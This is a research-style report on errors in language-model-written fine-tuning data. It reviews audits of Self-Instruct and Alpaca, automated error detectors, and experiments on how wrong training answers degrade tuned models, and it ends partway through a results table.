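# Defects in Fine-Tuning Data Written by Language Models, and Whether Teams of Models or Human Reviewers Can Catch Them

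## How language models write training examples, and what can go wrong

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on example instructions paired with the responses it should imitate. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. After pretraining alone, a model does not reliably do what a user asks. In an example from *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), a model given a long article and an instruction to summarise it will likely continue the article. SFT corrects this with thousands or millions of examples, each containing a request, any accompanying text, and the response to learn.

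Older instruction collections adapted existing language-processing benchmarks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people wrote every sample in them. Now a language model often writes the response, and sometimes the request as well. These examples are called generated data. The model that writes them is called the generator, or the teacher when a smaller model (the student) trains on its output.

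Language models can write millions of the examples in a single SFT dataset. The data for a large model from the chipmaker NVIDIA include 3.7 million responses to maths problems from two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, and 3.5 million worked solutions to programming problems from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, according to the technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Most of the problems came from existing collections, and the models wrote the answers. The developers of the Laguna coding models also generated "a large portion" of their SFT data in-house, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). *Grove MoE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason, that human-written examples are scarce and expensive.

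Errors in generated data can also spread from one company's files to another company's model. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model whose SFT corpus was built mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets. A person who spent one minute on each of NVIDIA's 7.2 million maths and code responses would need about 60 working years, so anyone who wants to catch mistakes at that scale has to rely on programs, other models, or people who see a small part of the data.

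### What the training rewards

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction with any input, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the response. $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to each token, given the instruction and the response tokens before it. The sum covers only the response. Developers write the formula in slightly different ways. *TUDUM* (2026), a report on a Turkish reasoning model, multiplies each term by a mask that is 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the sum by the length of the response, so that a long answer counts no more than a short one.

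None of these versions has a term for truth. Suppose the prompt in a training pair asks how long a train takes if it leaves at 09:40 and arrives at 10:05, and before training the model gives "25" a probability of 0.6 and "35" a probability of 0.05. The number token adds about 0.5 to the loss if the response in the data says 25 minutes, and about 3.0 if it says 35. Training raises the probability of whichever number the example contains, and here it pushes harder towards the wrong one because the model gave it a lower probability to begin with. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that language models in general have the objective of producing a plausible continuation of the text, whether or not it is true.

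Because the loss is computed only on response tokens, the model does not learn to reproduce the instruction, and a clumsy request does harm mainly through the response attached to it. NVIDIA's researchers wanted a model that could cope with a bad earlier turn without learning to write one, so they built conversations in which some earlier assistant replies are deliberately mediocre and computed the loss only on the final reply.

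### From seed tasks to a training set

Xiao and Zhu describe a widely used procedure called Self-Instruct, which starts from a pool of tasks that people wrote. The pool might hold requests to convert a recipe to metric units, find the cheapest dish on a menu and put some dates in order. A program draws a few of these and prompts the generator with them to write a new instruction, such as "Work out how long the journey takes from the timetable below." The program then prompts the generator again with some complete examples and the new instruction. The generator supplies an input, "Leeds 09:40, York 10:05", and a response, "The journey takes 25 minutes."

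A filter then compares the new pair with the pool and drops it if the pool already contains something similar. This pair passes, so it joins the pool, where it may serve as a pattern for later instructions. It also goes into the training set, and training raises the probability of its response. No step checks the subtraction. The filter measures only similarity, so it would also have passed the pair if the answer had been 35 minutes.

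Larger pipelines add checks. For GroveMoE, Wu and colleagues began with one to two million seed instances from human annotators and open-source material, and had models write new prompts. Several different models then proposed responses, and the pipeline kept only the acceptable ones. Fixed rules screened the code, maths and logic examples, and finally a language model scored every example against a detailed rubric. NVIDIA mostly used existing problems for its maths and code data instead of having models write new ones. This avoids some defects, since a programming contest problem normally includes everything needed to solve it, but it also limits the data to the kinds of thing people have already asked.

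### Defects and their causes

The timetable pair can go wrong in at least seven ways.

| Defect | What it would look like here |
|---|---|
| False answer | "The journey takes 35 minutes." |
| Missing input | The instruction mentions "the timetable below" and no timetable follows |
| Ambiguous request | The timetable lists an express and a stopping train, and the instruction does not pick one |
| Response that ignores the request | A paragraph about things to do in York |
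| Truncated response | "The train leaves at 09:40 and arrives at 10:05, so the" |
| Near-duplicate | "Use this timetable to find the length of the trip", with Leeds 09:45 and York 10:10 |
| Narrow range of tasks or style | Ten thousand pairs, nearly all about timetables or all with the same opening phrase |

A human or model reviewer who judges one pair at a time will miss near-duplicates and narrowness, however carefully they read, because finding these defects requires comparing pairs with each other.

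False answers have the best-studied cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They explain that to produce only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to distinguish valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at making this distinction, minus correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, this gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training often fails to fix the problem because most benchmarks give a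 point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

The floor applies to pretrained models and patternless facts, so it does not cover a slip in subtraction, which a program can catch. But it does suggest that generated data will be worst on concepts that are rare in the pretraining data. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models make things up more often about rarer concepts. Long, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation*, likewise expect more factual errors and wrong labels in long, complex or specialised examples. This is a problem because specialised fields are presumably also where human-written examples are hardest to get and generated ones most tempting.

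Missing inputs and ambiguous requests tend to come from the way examples are assembled. In the procedure above, the generator writes the instruction before any input exists, so the instruction can refer to a timetable that the next step never supplies. Many developers also use prompt templates with slots for topic, length or style, which a program fills from lists. Long and colleagues describe specifying such conditions as a widely adopted way to get variety, since the possible combinations multiply quickly. But a program that fills the slots at random will eventually pair a request to proofread with a table of departure times, and the generator will usually respond anyway. Responses that ignore the request often have a related cause. Long and colleagues trace irrelevant samples to ambiguous descriptions in prompts, which leave unclear what the developer wanted.

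Most truncation results from how pipelines limit and pack text. A pipeline typically caps the length of a response to save computing time, and a generator that reaches the cap stops mid-sentence. Cuts can also happen later, when developers pack many conversations into long sequences for training. NVIDIA's packing program neither shortens nor splits conversations, partly to avoid such cuts.

The pool encourages near-duplicates because the generator's earlier outputs become examples for it to imitate. Long and colleagues report that direct prompts often give highly repetitive output even at a high temperature, the sampling setting that makes unlikely words more likely.

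Fiction shows most clearly how narrow the output can get. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking four models from different developers for a story, using five simple phrasings. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. About half contained a lighthouse, and "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. One of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so the researchers could look for the source. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data (the data used after pretraining) contained any of the 11 words, so frequency in that data does not explain the repetition. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that alignment training steers the model away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other post-training stories, but they did not test this.

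A second possible cause is human preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators prefer responses to which a pretrained model already assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A generator trained to satisfy those preferences would tend to write conventional responses. SFT alone seems a less likely cause. In the same paper's experiments, some models were too varied for the target data and others too uniform, and fine-tuning could bring either kind closer to the target.

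### Who reviews, and what a reviewer can do

Developers have proposed two broad remedies. In a multi-agent pipeline, several language models work on the same examples in roles such as writer, critic or judge. Each model in a role is an agent, but several agents may be the same model with different prompts, which greatly affects how independent their judgments are. In human-in-the-loop review, people inspect, correct or reject examples, or rework the prompts that produce them.

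Model and human reviewers both have known weaknesses. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, surveys work on LLM judges, which are models that score an example or pick the better of two. These judges tend to favour output from their own model family, longer answers, and whichever answer comes first. To reduce these biases, developers can swap the order, correct for length and use a judge from another family. Song also covers schemes that pool several judges or have them debate, and notes that people often disagree about complex reasoning and code, so human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. Long and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a model to identify its own mistakes, and warn that human relabelling can be too expensive for a working project.

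Whoever does the reviewing, there are four different things to do with a doubtful example, and NVIDIA's team did all four.

For the chat data, the model GLM-5 wrote several replies to each prompt, and a separate scoring model picked the best. This works only if at least one reply is good, because if they all give the wrong answer of 35 minutes, the selected reply will too.

They translated safety data into six languages, then used a program to translate each example back into English and discard it if its similarity to the original fell below 0.8. This removed roughly 10 to 15% of the examples in each language. People then looked at the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to check whether the filter was catching real failures. Rejecting examples is easy, but it can bias the remaining data. For example, a filter that keeps a question only when several models agree on the answer will probably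 discard more hard questions than easy ones.

One group of researchers added a light editing step after translating maths, code and science examples. Editing saves examples that would otherwise be rejected, but the editor may introduce new errors. The researchers also changed how they translated. Translating line by line had produced poor data, so they switched to translating each example as a whole, and tests on Japanese data showed significant improvements. Changing a prompt or procedure can prevent thousands of bad examples, provided someone has noticed what those examples have in common.

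### Correctness and training value

An example is correct if the request is complete and answerable and the response answers it truthfully. It has training value if a model performs better after training on it, usually as measured by benchmark scores. The difference matters for the evidence later in this report, because a method can improve correctness without changing training value, or the reverse.

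In *Micius-Flash*, the Micius Team (2026) handled the two separately when building data for a semiconductor engineering model. The team checked whether each question gave all its conditions and was solvable, and whether the answer was right and agreed with the source. It then ran small-scale fine-tuning on the data and tested the resulting model to find topics and difficulty levels where it was still weak.

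Correct examples can have little value, or do harm. A model learns almost nothing from the thousandth correct timetable pair that it did not learn from the first hundred. NVIDIA's researchers found harmful examples in recordings of coding agents working on real software bugs. Many runs completed the task but "would teach undesirable behaviors". In these runs, the agent kept cycling between edits and tests, never ran the tests, or left debugging statements in the finished code. The researchers filtered these runs out.

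A wrong example could in principle be worth keeping, because a response with the wrong number of minutes can still show a model how to read a timetable and set out a calculation. Xiao and Zhu describe the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and fine-tuning mostly brings out what is already there. As support, they cite an experiment in which a 65-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, rivalled models that had received much more fine-tuning. If the hypothesis holds, the form of a response might matter more than its facts, and wrong examples would fairly often be worth keeping. However, Kalai and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning on new information can reduce false answers at first and increase them later, which is some evidence against relying too heavily on the hypothesis.

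Correctness and training value also take different work to measure. Checking correctness requires knowing the right answer. Measuring training value requires training a model on the dataset and scoring it on a benchmark. Because that score depends on the whole dataset, the model and the benchmark, it can't be used to identify a bad pair. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that most published evaluations of generated data use such scores, and that direct assessment of the data is comparatively underdeveloped. A dataset can therefore gain a good reputation before anyone has counted its errors.

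## Errors counted in Self-Instruct and Alpaca

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the first counts of errors in generated data. The researchers used the Self-Instruct procedure to produce about 52,000 instructions, and one of them checked 200 examples by hand. Of those, 46% had at least one fault.

### From 175 tasks to 52,000

Wang and colleagues wrote the 175 seed tasks with their labmates at the University of Washington. To generate more, they used the original GPT-3, which was pretrained but not instruction-tuned. In each round, a program put eight instructions into a prompt, six from the seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.

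Self-Instruct usually had GPT-3 write the input before the response. This worked badly for classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short list of labels. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none. For classification tasks, Self-Instruct therefore had GPT-3 choose a label first and then write an input to fit it.

The filter for similar instructions used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed. If that sequence has $k$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual balanced form of the score is

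$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2k}{m+n}$$

A new instruction was added to the pool only if its similarity score was below 0.7 against every instruction already there. "Write a story about a cat" shares five of its six words with "Write a story about a dog", so it scores 0.83 and is rejected. "Write a poem about a cat" shares only four words with the dog instruction, so it scores 0.67 and is added.

Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, instructions of unusual length, and responses that repeated the input. One rule, which had some bearing on correctness, dropped examples with the same input but different responses. It could catch a mistake only if GPT-3 gave conflicting answers to the same question. After filtering, 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples remained. The dataset cost about $600 to produce.

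### The audit of 200 examples

For each of 200 random instructions, the auditor took one example and asked a separate question about each field.

| Field | Question | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Does it describe a valid task? | 8% |
| Input | Is it appropriate for the instruction? | 21% |
| Response | Is it correct and acceptable? | 42% |
| Whole example | Are all three fields valid? | 46% |

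Whole examples have the highest error rate because a single bad field makes the whole example faulty. If faults had struck the three fields independently, only 0.92 × 0.79 × 0.58, or 42%, of the examples would have been fully valid. The actual share was higher because faults clustered in the same examples, with a bad instruction or input usually leading to a bad response. In one example, the instruction is to find who in a group has the highest salary, the input lists a row of unexplained numbers for each person, and the response is "Highest salary".

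Only 4% of the examples had an acceptable response but a fault elsewhere. One published example is an instruction to identify an author's attitude to part-time work, but it includes no text. GPT-3 made up a paragraph in favour of part-time work and then correctly described its author as positive.

The 46% figure comes from a sample of 200, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points. It also rests on one person's judgment. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on a related task, in which two of them graded model answers on a four-level scale. Their kappa was 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), which is only moderate, so a second auditor might well have reached a noticeably different figure.

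GPT-3 still improved greatly after training on this data. The researchers tested it on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a human-assembled collection of language-processing tasks, and scored its answers by their ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers. The score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which was trained on human demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8.

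Part of the explanation is that GPT-3 started from a low baseline. Before fine-tuning, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have. Even an example with a wrong answer can teach a model to answer briefly and then stop. The gain on this benchmark levelled off after several hundred instructions, which is more consistent with learning a format than with learning facts. Wang and colleagues also argue that most of the faulty examples were still in the right format or partly correct.

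GPT-3 did improve with better responses, though. When the researchers had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite every response in the training data, GPT-3 trained on the new version did 10% better on a separate set of 252 practical instructions. The new responses presumably differed in style and detail as well as accuracy, so the gain can't be attributed to fixing errors alone.

### Alpaca and its clean-up

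In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) repeated the Self-Instruct exercise in *Alpaca*. They started from the same 175 seeds but simplified the pipeline and used text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. Generating 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on them cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, the resulting model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

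Taori and colleagues warned that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, even compared with text-davinci-003, and showed it giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They did not report how many of the training examples were wrong.

Volunteers began cleaning Alpaca's data eight days after its release, and 11 people have contributed 175 sets of changes, according to the *AlpacaDataCleaned* entry on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The problems they found included empty responses and inconsistent formats, according to *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023). The volunteers corrected a subset of the examples, and a model trained on the cleaned data performed better. *CoachLM* says the corrections were made with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, while *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) describes a mixture of rules and manual editing.

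Rules of this kind can detect an empty field, but not whether a response answers the question. Liu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Huawei had 17 professional language experts review about 6,000 random Alpaca examples. The experts first set aside 1,088 as unsuitable for revision, then found deficiencies in 2,301 (46.8%) of the rest.

The two audits counted different things, so the closeness to Self-Instruct's 46% is a coincidence. Liu and colleagues' experts revised any example that scored below 95 out of 100 on a scale that included warmth, layout and richness of detail. In 43.7% of the revised examples, the main change to the response was to add depth or explanation, and in 23.3% it was to adjust layout or tone. Correcting miscalculations, factual mistakes and lapses of common sense was the main change in only 6.7%, or about 3% of all the examples reviewed. Another 24.5%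 of the revisions mixed fluency with relevance and logic, so probably between 3% and 15% of all the examples reviewed had a serious fault in the response.

That range excludes the examples the experts had set aside. About 450 of these had missing or invalid inputs, such as a request to title an article, with only a placeholder in place of the link. About 300 more were too specialised for the experts to judge, and factual errors may well be more common among them. Alpaca's responses look more accurate than Self-Instruct's, as expected from a stronger generator, but the reviewers and criteria differed, so it is hard to say by how much.

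Putting the experts' revisions back into the dataset raised the trained model's win rate in head-to-head comparisons by an average of 8.4%. Since few of the revisions fixed facts, most of that gain probably came from fuller and better-presented responses. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for the training value of editing in general than for that of correcting errors.

The review took 129 person-days. At that pace, reviewing all of Alpaca, which cost under $500 to generate, would take about 1,100 person-days. Liu and colleagues then trained a model to imitate the experts' edits, and other researchers have since used agents to revise Alpaca.

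### Can a program find the errors?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues, most of them at LMU Munich, tested a cheaper approach. They took 300 Alpaca examples that no longer appeared in the cleaned version and paired each with its closest match there. Three of the researchers compared the pairs without knowing which example came from which version, and kept only the judgments on which all three agreed. That left 146 examples with a clear error and 173 without. These counts don't give Alpaca's error rate, because the researchers chose examples that the volunteers had already changed or removed.

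They then fine-tuned small models on the entire dataset, errors included, and recorded how much probability each model gave to the words of each response as training went on. The idea is that a model will find a wrong response harder to learn. The most successful of their four scores was the average probability, with a minus sign so that a higher score means a more suspicious example:

$$\text{suspicion} = -\frac{1}{EL}\sum_{e,\,l} p_{e,l}$$

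Here $E$ is the number of passes through the data, $L$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_{e,l}$ is the probability the model gives to token $l$ during pass $e$. The other three scores used perplexity (a measure of how surprising the whole response is), the probability of the least likely token, and the gap between each token and the most likely alternative.

To grade the detectors, the researchers ranked the examples from most to least suspicious and computed average precision, which is 100 if every faulty example ranks above every sound one. On the Alpaca examples, a random order would score about 45, and the best detector scored 55.4. The table shows that detector's performance on each of the researchers' error types.

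| Error type | Example from Alpaca | Number found | Detector | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | "No input required." left in the input field | 77 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Needs images, tables or web access | Summarise a news article, given only its address | 29 | 61.5 | 50.9 |
| Factual or arithmetical error | The mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 is 6.4 (it is 6.8) | 14 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Incorrect output | Asked about 2, 4 and 2008, answers about 2, 4 and 8 | 13 | 62.6 | 37.0 |
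| Underspecified input | Tweet about an article that is missing | 13 | 72.2 | 48.0 |
| Formatting | None in this sample | 0 | – | – |

The detector was almost useless on noise, which made up more than half the errors. That may not matter much, because a simple text search can find a leftover "No input required." The detector did better on errors that a text search misses, but those figures are uncertain because there were only 13 to 29 examples of each kind. The researchers also chose the best of 16 combinations of score and model size using the same examples they used to report the detector's performance, so 55.4 probably overstates that performance a little.

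A detector that does well on planted errors may do much worse on real ones. On natural errors in Super-NaturalInstructions, 13 of the 16 combinations did worse than a random order. On errors the researchers planted, for instance by cutting prompts in half or swapping responses between examples, the best detector scored 84.3, against 50 for a random order.

### What the errors did to tuned models

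In a small experiment, Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained one model on Super-NaturalInstructions data with errors in about 8% of the examples, and another on the same tasks with those examples corrected. The models scored 35.7 and 35.9 respectively, a negligible difference. The first model also gave correct answers to some questions that had wrong answers in its training data.

A consistent error, however, did carry over into the output of T0, an earlier instruction-tuned model. One prompt template appeared many times in its training data, always with an empty response because of a processing fault. When the researchers gave T0 that template, it always returned an empty response.

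Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, studied a much higher proportion of errors. They first labelled 800 examples, 200 from each of four generated datasets, including Self-Instruct and the cleaned Alpaca. They used four labels: incomprehensible instruction, inconsistent input, inconsistent output (a response of the wrong kind) and incorrect output. Errors were more common in closed tasks, which have a definite answer, than in open ones such as creative writing. This could be partly because a definite answer is easier to prove wrong.

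Their labels also show how much an error rate depends on the definition of an error. One example from the cleaned Alpaca asks for a description of a photo that isn't provided, and the response says the model can't see photos and asks the user to describe it. Das and colleagues count this as an error because nobody could follow the instruction. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for missing input instead of inventing it, and by that standard the response is a good training example.

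Das and colleagues then corrupted half of a 10,000-example training set. A program replaced "True" with "False" and numbers with random numbers, and GPT-4 rewrote longer responses to make them wrong. Llama 2 did worse after training on the corrupted version of Super-NaturalInstructions than on the original. So a model can tolerate errors in 8% of its training data but do worse with errors in 50%, though the two experiments used different models and different kinds of error, and neither tested error rates between those two figures.

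The same researchers compared uncorrupted datasets of equal size and concluded that human-written data gave better results than generated data. Their scores support this only in part. On FLAN 2021, a test set built from existing language-processing tasks, ROUGE scores were 0.139 for Dolly (written by people), 0.121 for the cleaned Alpaca, 0.081 for Super-NaturalInstructions (also human-made) and 0.051 for Self-Instruct. On a set of more open-ended requests, the cleaned Alpaca scored highest, with 0.191 to Dolly's 0.085. Self-Instruct did much worse than the cleaned Alpaca on both tests. Its higher error rate may be one reason, but its responses also came from a weaker model and averaged only 19 words.

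### Newer generators

GPT-3's error rates are a poor guide to those of the models that generated data in 2025 and 2026, and there seems to be no published audit of a general English instruction dataset from those years. The recent audits cover specialised data and report lower rates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 40,000 examples from school textbooks and other reference material for the Tajik chatbot described in *Soro* (2026). People checked several hundred of them and found a "low defect rate". A clinician auditing medical data for *MeditronFO* (2026) rejected 16.7% of 60 items. Other researchers have audited answers to questions about studying abroad.

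For comparison, *X-Coder* (2026) checked 150 random programming tasks from its generated SFT data. It judged 10% of the tasks to be poorly defined and 12.7% of the chosen solutions to be wrong, even though the pipeline had already tested solutions and test cases against each other. The expected outputs of the generated tests were also wrong in 12.7% of tasks. In 94% of those cases, the task never specified a format for input and output, and the pipeline gave it tests with empty expected outputs. The developers added a rule to reject such tasks before building the final dataset.

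Those empty outputs are similar to the missing articles in Alpaca, since both come from how the pipeline assembled the data. A better generator should make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but it can't supply information that the pipeline never gave it, so assembly faults may well persist when the model changes. Longer responses also offset gains in accuracy. A solution with 20 steps, each 99% likely to be right, has about an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake, and many responses in current training data have far more steps.

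## What wrong answers do to the trained model

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) describes a model that gave worse advice after training on generated data. Hosen, a researcher at Sharda University in India, wanted an adviser for students who hope to study abroad, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on conversations that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote in 2024. Hosen audited both the finished model and the data, so readers can compare the mistakes in each.

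A program wrote the students' questions by filling templates with random values, such as a country, a degree and a source of funding. Some combinations made no sense. One question was about a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School, which doesn't offer that degree, and Gemini made up entry requirements for it.

The automatic checks detected none of this. All 2,676 conversations had a valid format, with alternating speakers and no empty fields. Hosen's scripts found no duplicate or near-duplicate conversations, and only four answers that repeated within a conversation. No script compared an answer with an official source.

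Hosen fine-tuned Mistral on 2,274 of the conversations and took 50 test prompts from the rest. An LLM judge from the Claude Sonnet family scored the answers without being told which model wrote them. It preferred the original model on 23 prompts (46%) and the fine-tuned version on 9 (18%), with 18 ties. Average accuracy fell from 2.14 to 1.74 on a scale of 0 to 3. The original model declined or hedged on only two prompts and the fine-tuned model on one, so avoiding hard questions does not explain the original's better results.

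The judge gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 prompts, and scored the original higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive cases against government, university and scholarship pages. In four of these cases, the fine-tuned model had stated a falsehood and the original had not. Hosen then searched the training data for similar mistakes.

| Subject | Fine-tuned model's error | Closest error in the training data |
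|---|---|---|
| Healthcare in Australia | International students qualify for Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months | They may qualify after 12 months |
| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Names scholarships that do not appear to exist | Says Commonwealth Scholarships include Brazil, which is not in the Commonwealth |
| Medicine at Stanford | Explains how to apply for a "Bachelor of Medicine" that Stanford does not offer | Gives entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford |
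| Harvard Medical School | All applicants must submit scores from the GRE, a general graduate test | Gives requirements for the non-existent data science degree |

The two Medicare errors match closely because both rest on the false premise that students qualify by staying long enough. A student who believed it might skip the health insurance that the visa requires. The other three matches are looser. The two Harvard errors are different claims about the same school, and the Oxford one is debatable because Oxford's medical degree is a Bachelor of Medicine and Bachelor of Surgery. The table is good evidence that the data contained the kinds of mistakes the model later made, but weaker evidence that particular examples caused particular mistakes.

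To estimate the error rate, Hosen drew 40 random training answers and checked them with the same judge, and with outside sources for each disputed claim. Eleven answers (28%) contained a clear falsehood or fabrication. Counting less certain errors raises this to 16 (40%). Typical errors included invented minimum test scores and statistics credited to real organisations. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be between about 16% and 55%. Conversations have 2.6 answers on average, so if errors fell independently, an error rate of 28% per answer would mean that more than half of conversations contain an error.

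### Why similarity rose while accuracy fell

Hosen also compared both models' answers with the reference answers in the test set, and here the fine-tuned model did better. ROUGE-L rose from 0.194 to 0.213. BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of words to compare texts by meaning, rose from 0.098 to 0.161.

Gemini wrote the reference answers too, and fine-tuning made the model more likely to produce text like Gemini's, including its headings, confident specifics and false claims. These scores therefore measure how closely a model imitates Gemini. If a reference answer falsely states that students can get Medicare after a year, an answer that gives six months shares most of its words, while a correct answer that they can't get it at all shares fewer. If Hosen had reported only these scores, the adviser would have looked like a success.

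The size of the effect is uncertain because Hosen trained one model once, and one judge scored each answer once. Judges from the same family assessed both the models and the data, so a shared bias could have affected both results. The judge's scores also determined which answers Hosen checked. Gemini 1.0 Pro was a weak generator by current standards, so the 28 to 40% range should not be applied to newer data.

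Hosen also describes a decisive test that nobody has run. It would compare the original and fine-tuned models on two groups of questions, one where the related training answers are correct and one where they are wrong. If fine-tuning increased errors only in the second group, the wrong answers would be the cause, but if it increased them in both, something else about the training would have caused some of them.

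### How much wrong data it takes

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, and set the share of wrong answers at 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90%. Outside coding, they tested obvious and subtle errors separately. An obvious error might be the claim that home insurance never covers fire, and a subtle one might be that a US patent goes to whoever invented something first, which is no longer the rule.

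An LLM judge then rated each model's answers to new questions on a five-point scale from excellent to dangerous. The table gives the percentage of answers in the bottom two categories, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Wrong examples | Code | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Health, obvious | Health, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 85 | 67 | 77 | 84 | 90 | 85 |
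| 75% | 29 | 58 | 6 | 56 | 22 | 41 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract says that 10 to 25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance in the domain, but its results section calls the effects of the same amounts "insignificant". The results section is right on this measure. When a quarter of the examples were wrong, bad answers were about as rare as before fine-tuning. They became much more common only once over half the examples were wrong, and in five of the seven columns the largest increase came between 75% and 90% wrong data.

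The strongest evidence for the abstract's version is the share of answers rated excellent. When only 10% of the data was obviously wrong, that share fell from 89% to 16% in finance, from 92% to 42% in health and from 78% to 9% in law. But in finance the share barely changed with more errors. It was 14% with 25% of the data wrong and 17% with 50% wrong, which suggests that wrong answers weren't the main cause of the fall. A likelier cause is that the correct examples were plainer than GPT-4o's usual answers, and the model learned to write like the examples. Ouyang and colleagues could have checked this by training a model on correct examples alone. Instead, their graphs use the untuned GPT-4o as the point for 100% correct data.

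Subtle errors also look less harmful than obvious ones in the middle rows. The difference may be partly real, but a language model judge will also miss subtle mistakes more often than obvious ones in the answers it grades.

So GPT-4o coped with 25% wrong answers, while Hosen's much smaller model did worse after training on data with a roughly similar error rate. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the number of passes through the data (one for GPT-4o, three for Mistral). I suspect the pattern of errors matters as well, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose a share $q$ of the training answers to some question is wrong, spread evenly over $k$ different wrong answers. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which are $1-q$ for the right answer and $q/k$ for each wrong one. A model that gives its most probable answer will then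 be right as long as

$$1 - q > \frac{q}{k}, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If all the wrong answers agree, the model switches to the wrong answer once they exceed 50% of the answers. If they are spread evenly over nine alternatives, the model keeps giving the right answer until they reach 90%. A generator with a misconception repeats it, so the error rate $q$ could be close to 1 for Australian healthcare even when it is 0.3 for the dataset as a whole.

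Errors placed at random do less damage to a model, but they still do some. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples for three small or old models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). To create wrong answers, it switched a review's label between positive and negative, or swapped in an unrelated answer or translation. In separate runs, it left the answers unchanged and added typing or grammar mistakes to the input.

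| Task and score | Model | Clean data | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging reviews (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Answering from a passage (word overlap) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
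| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| English to French (phrase overlap) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

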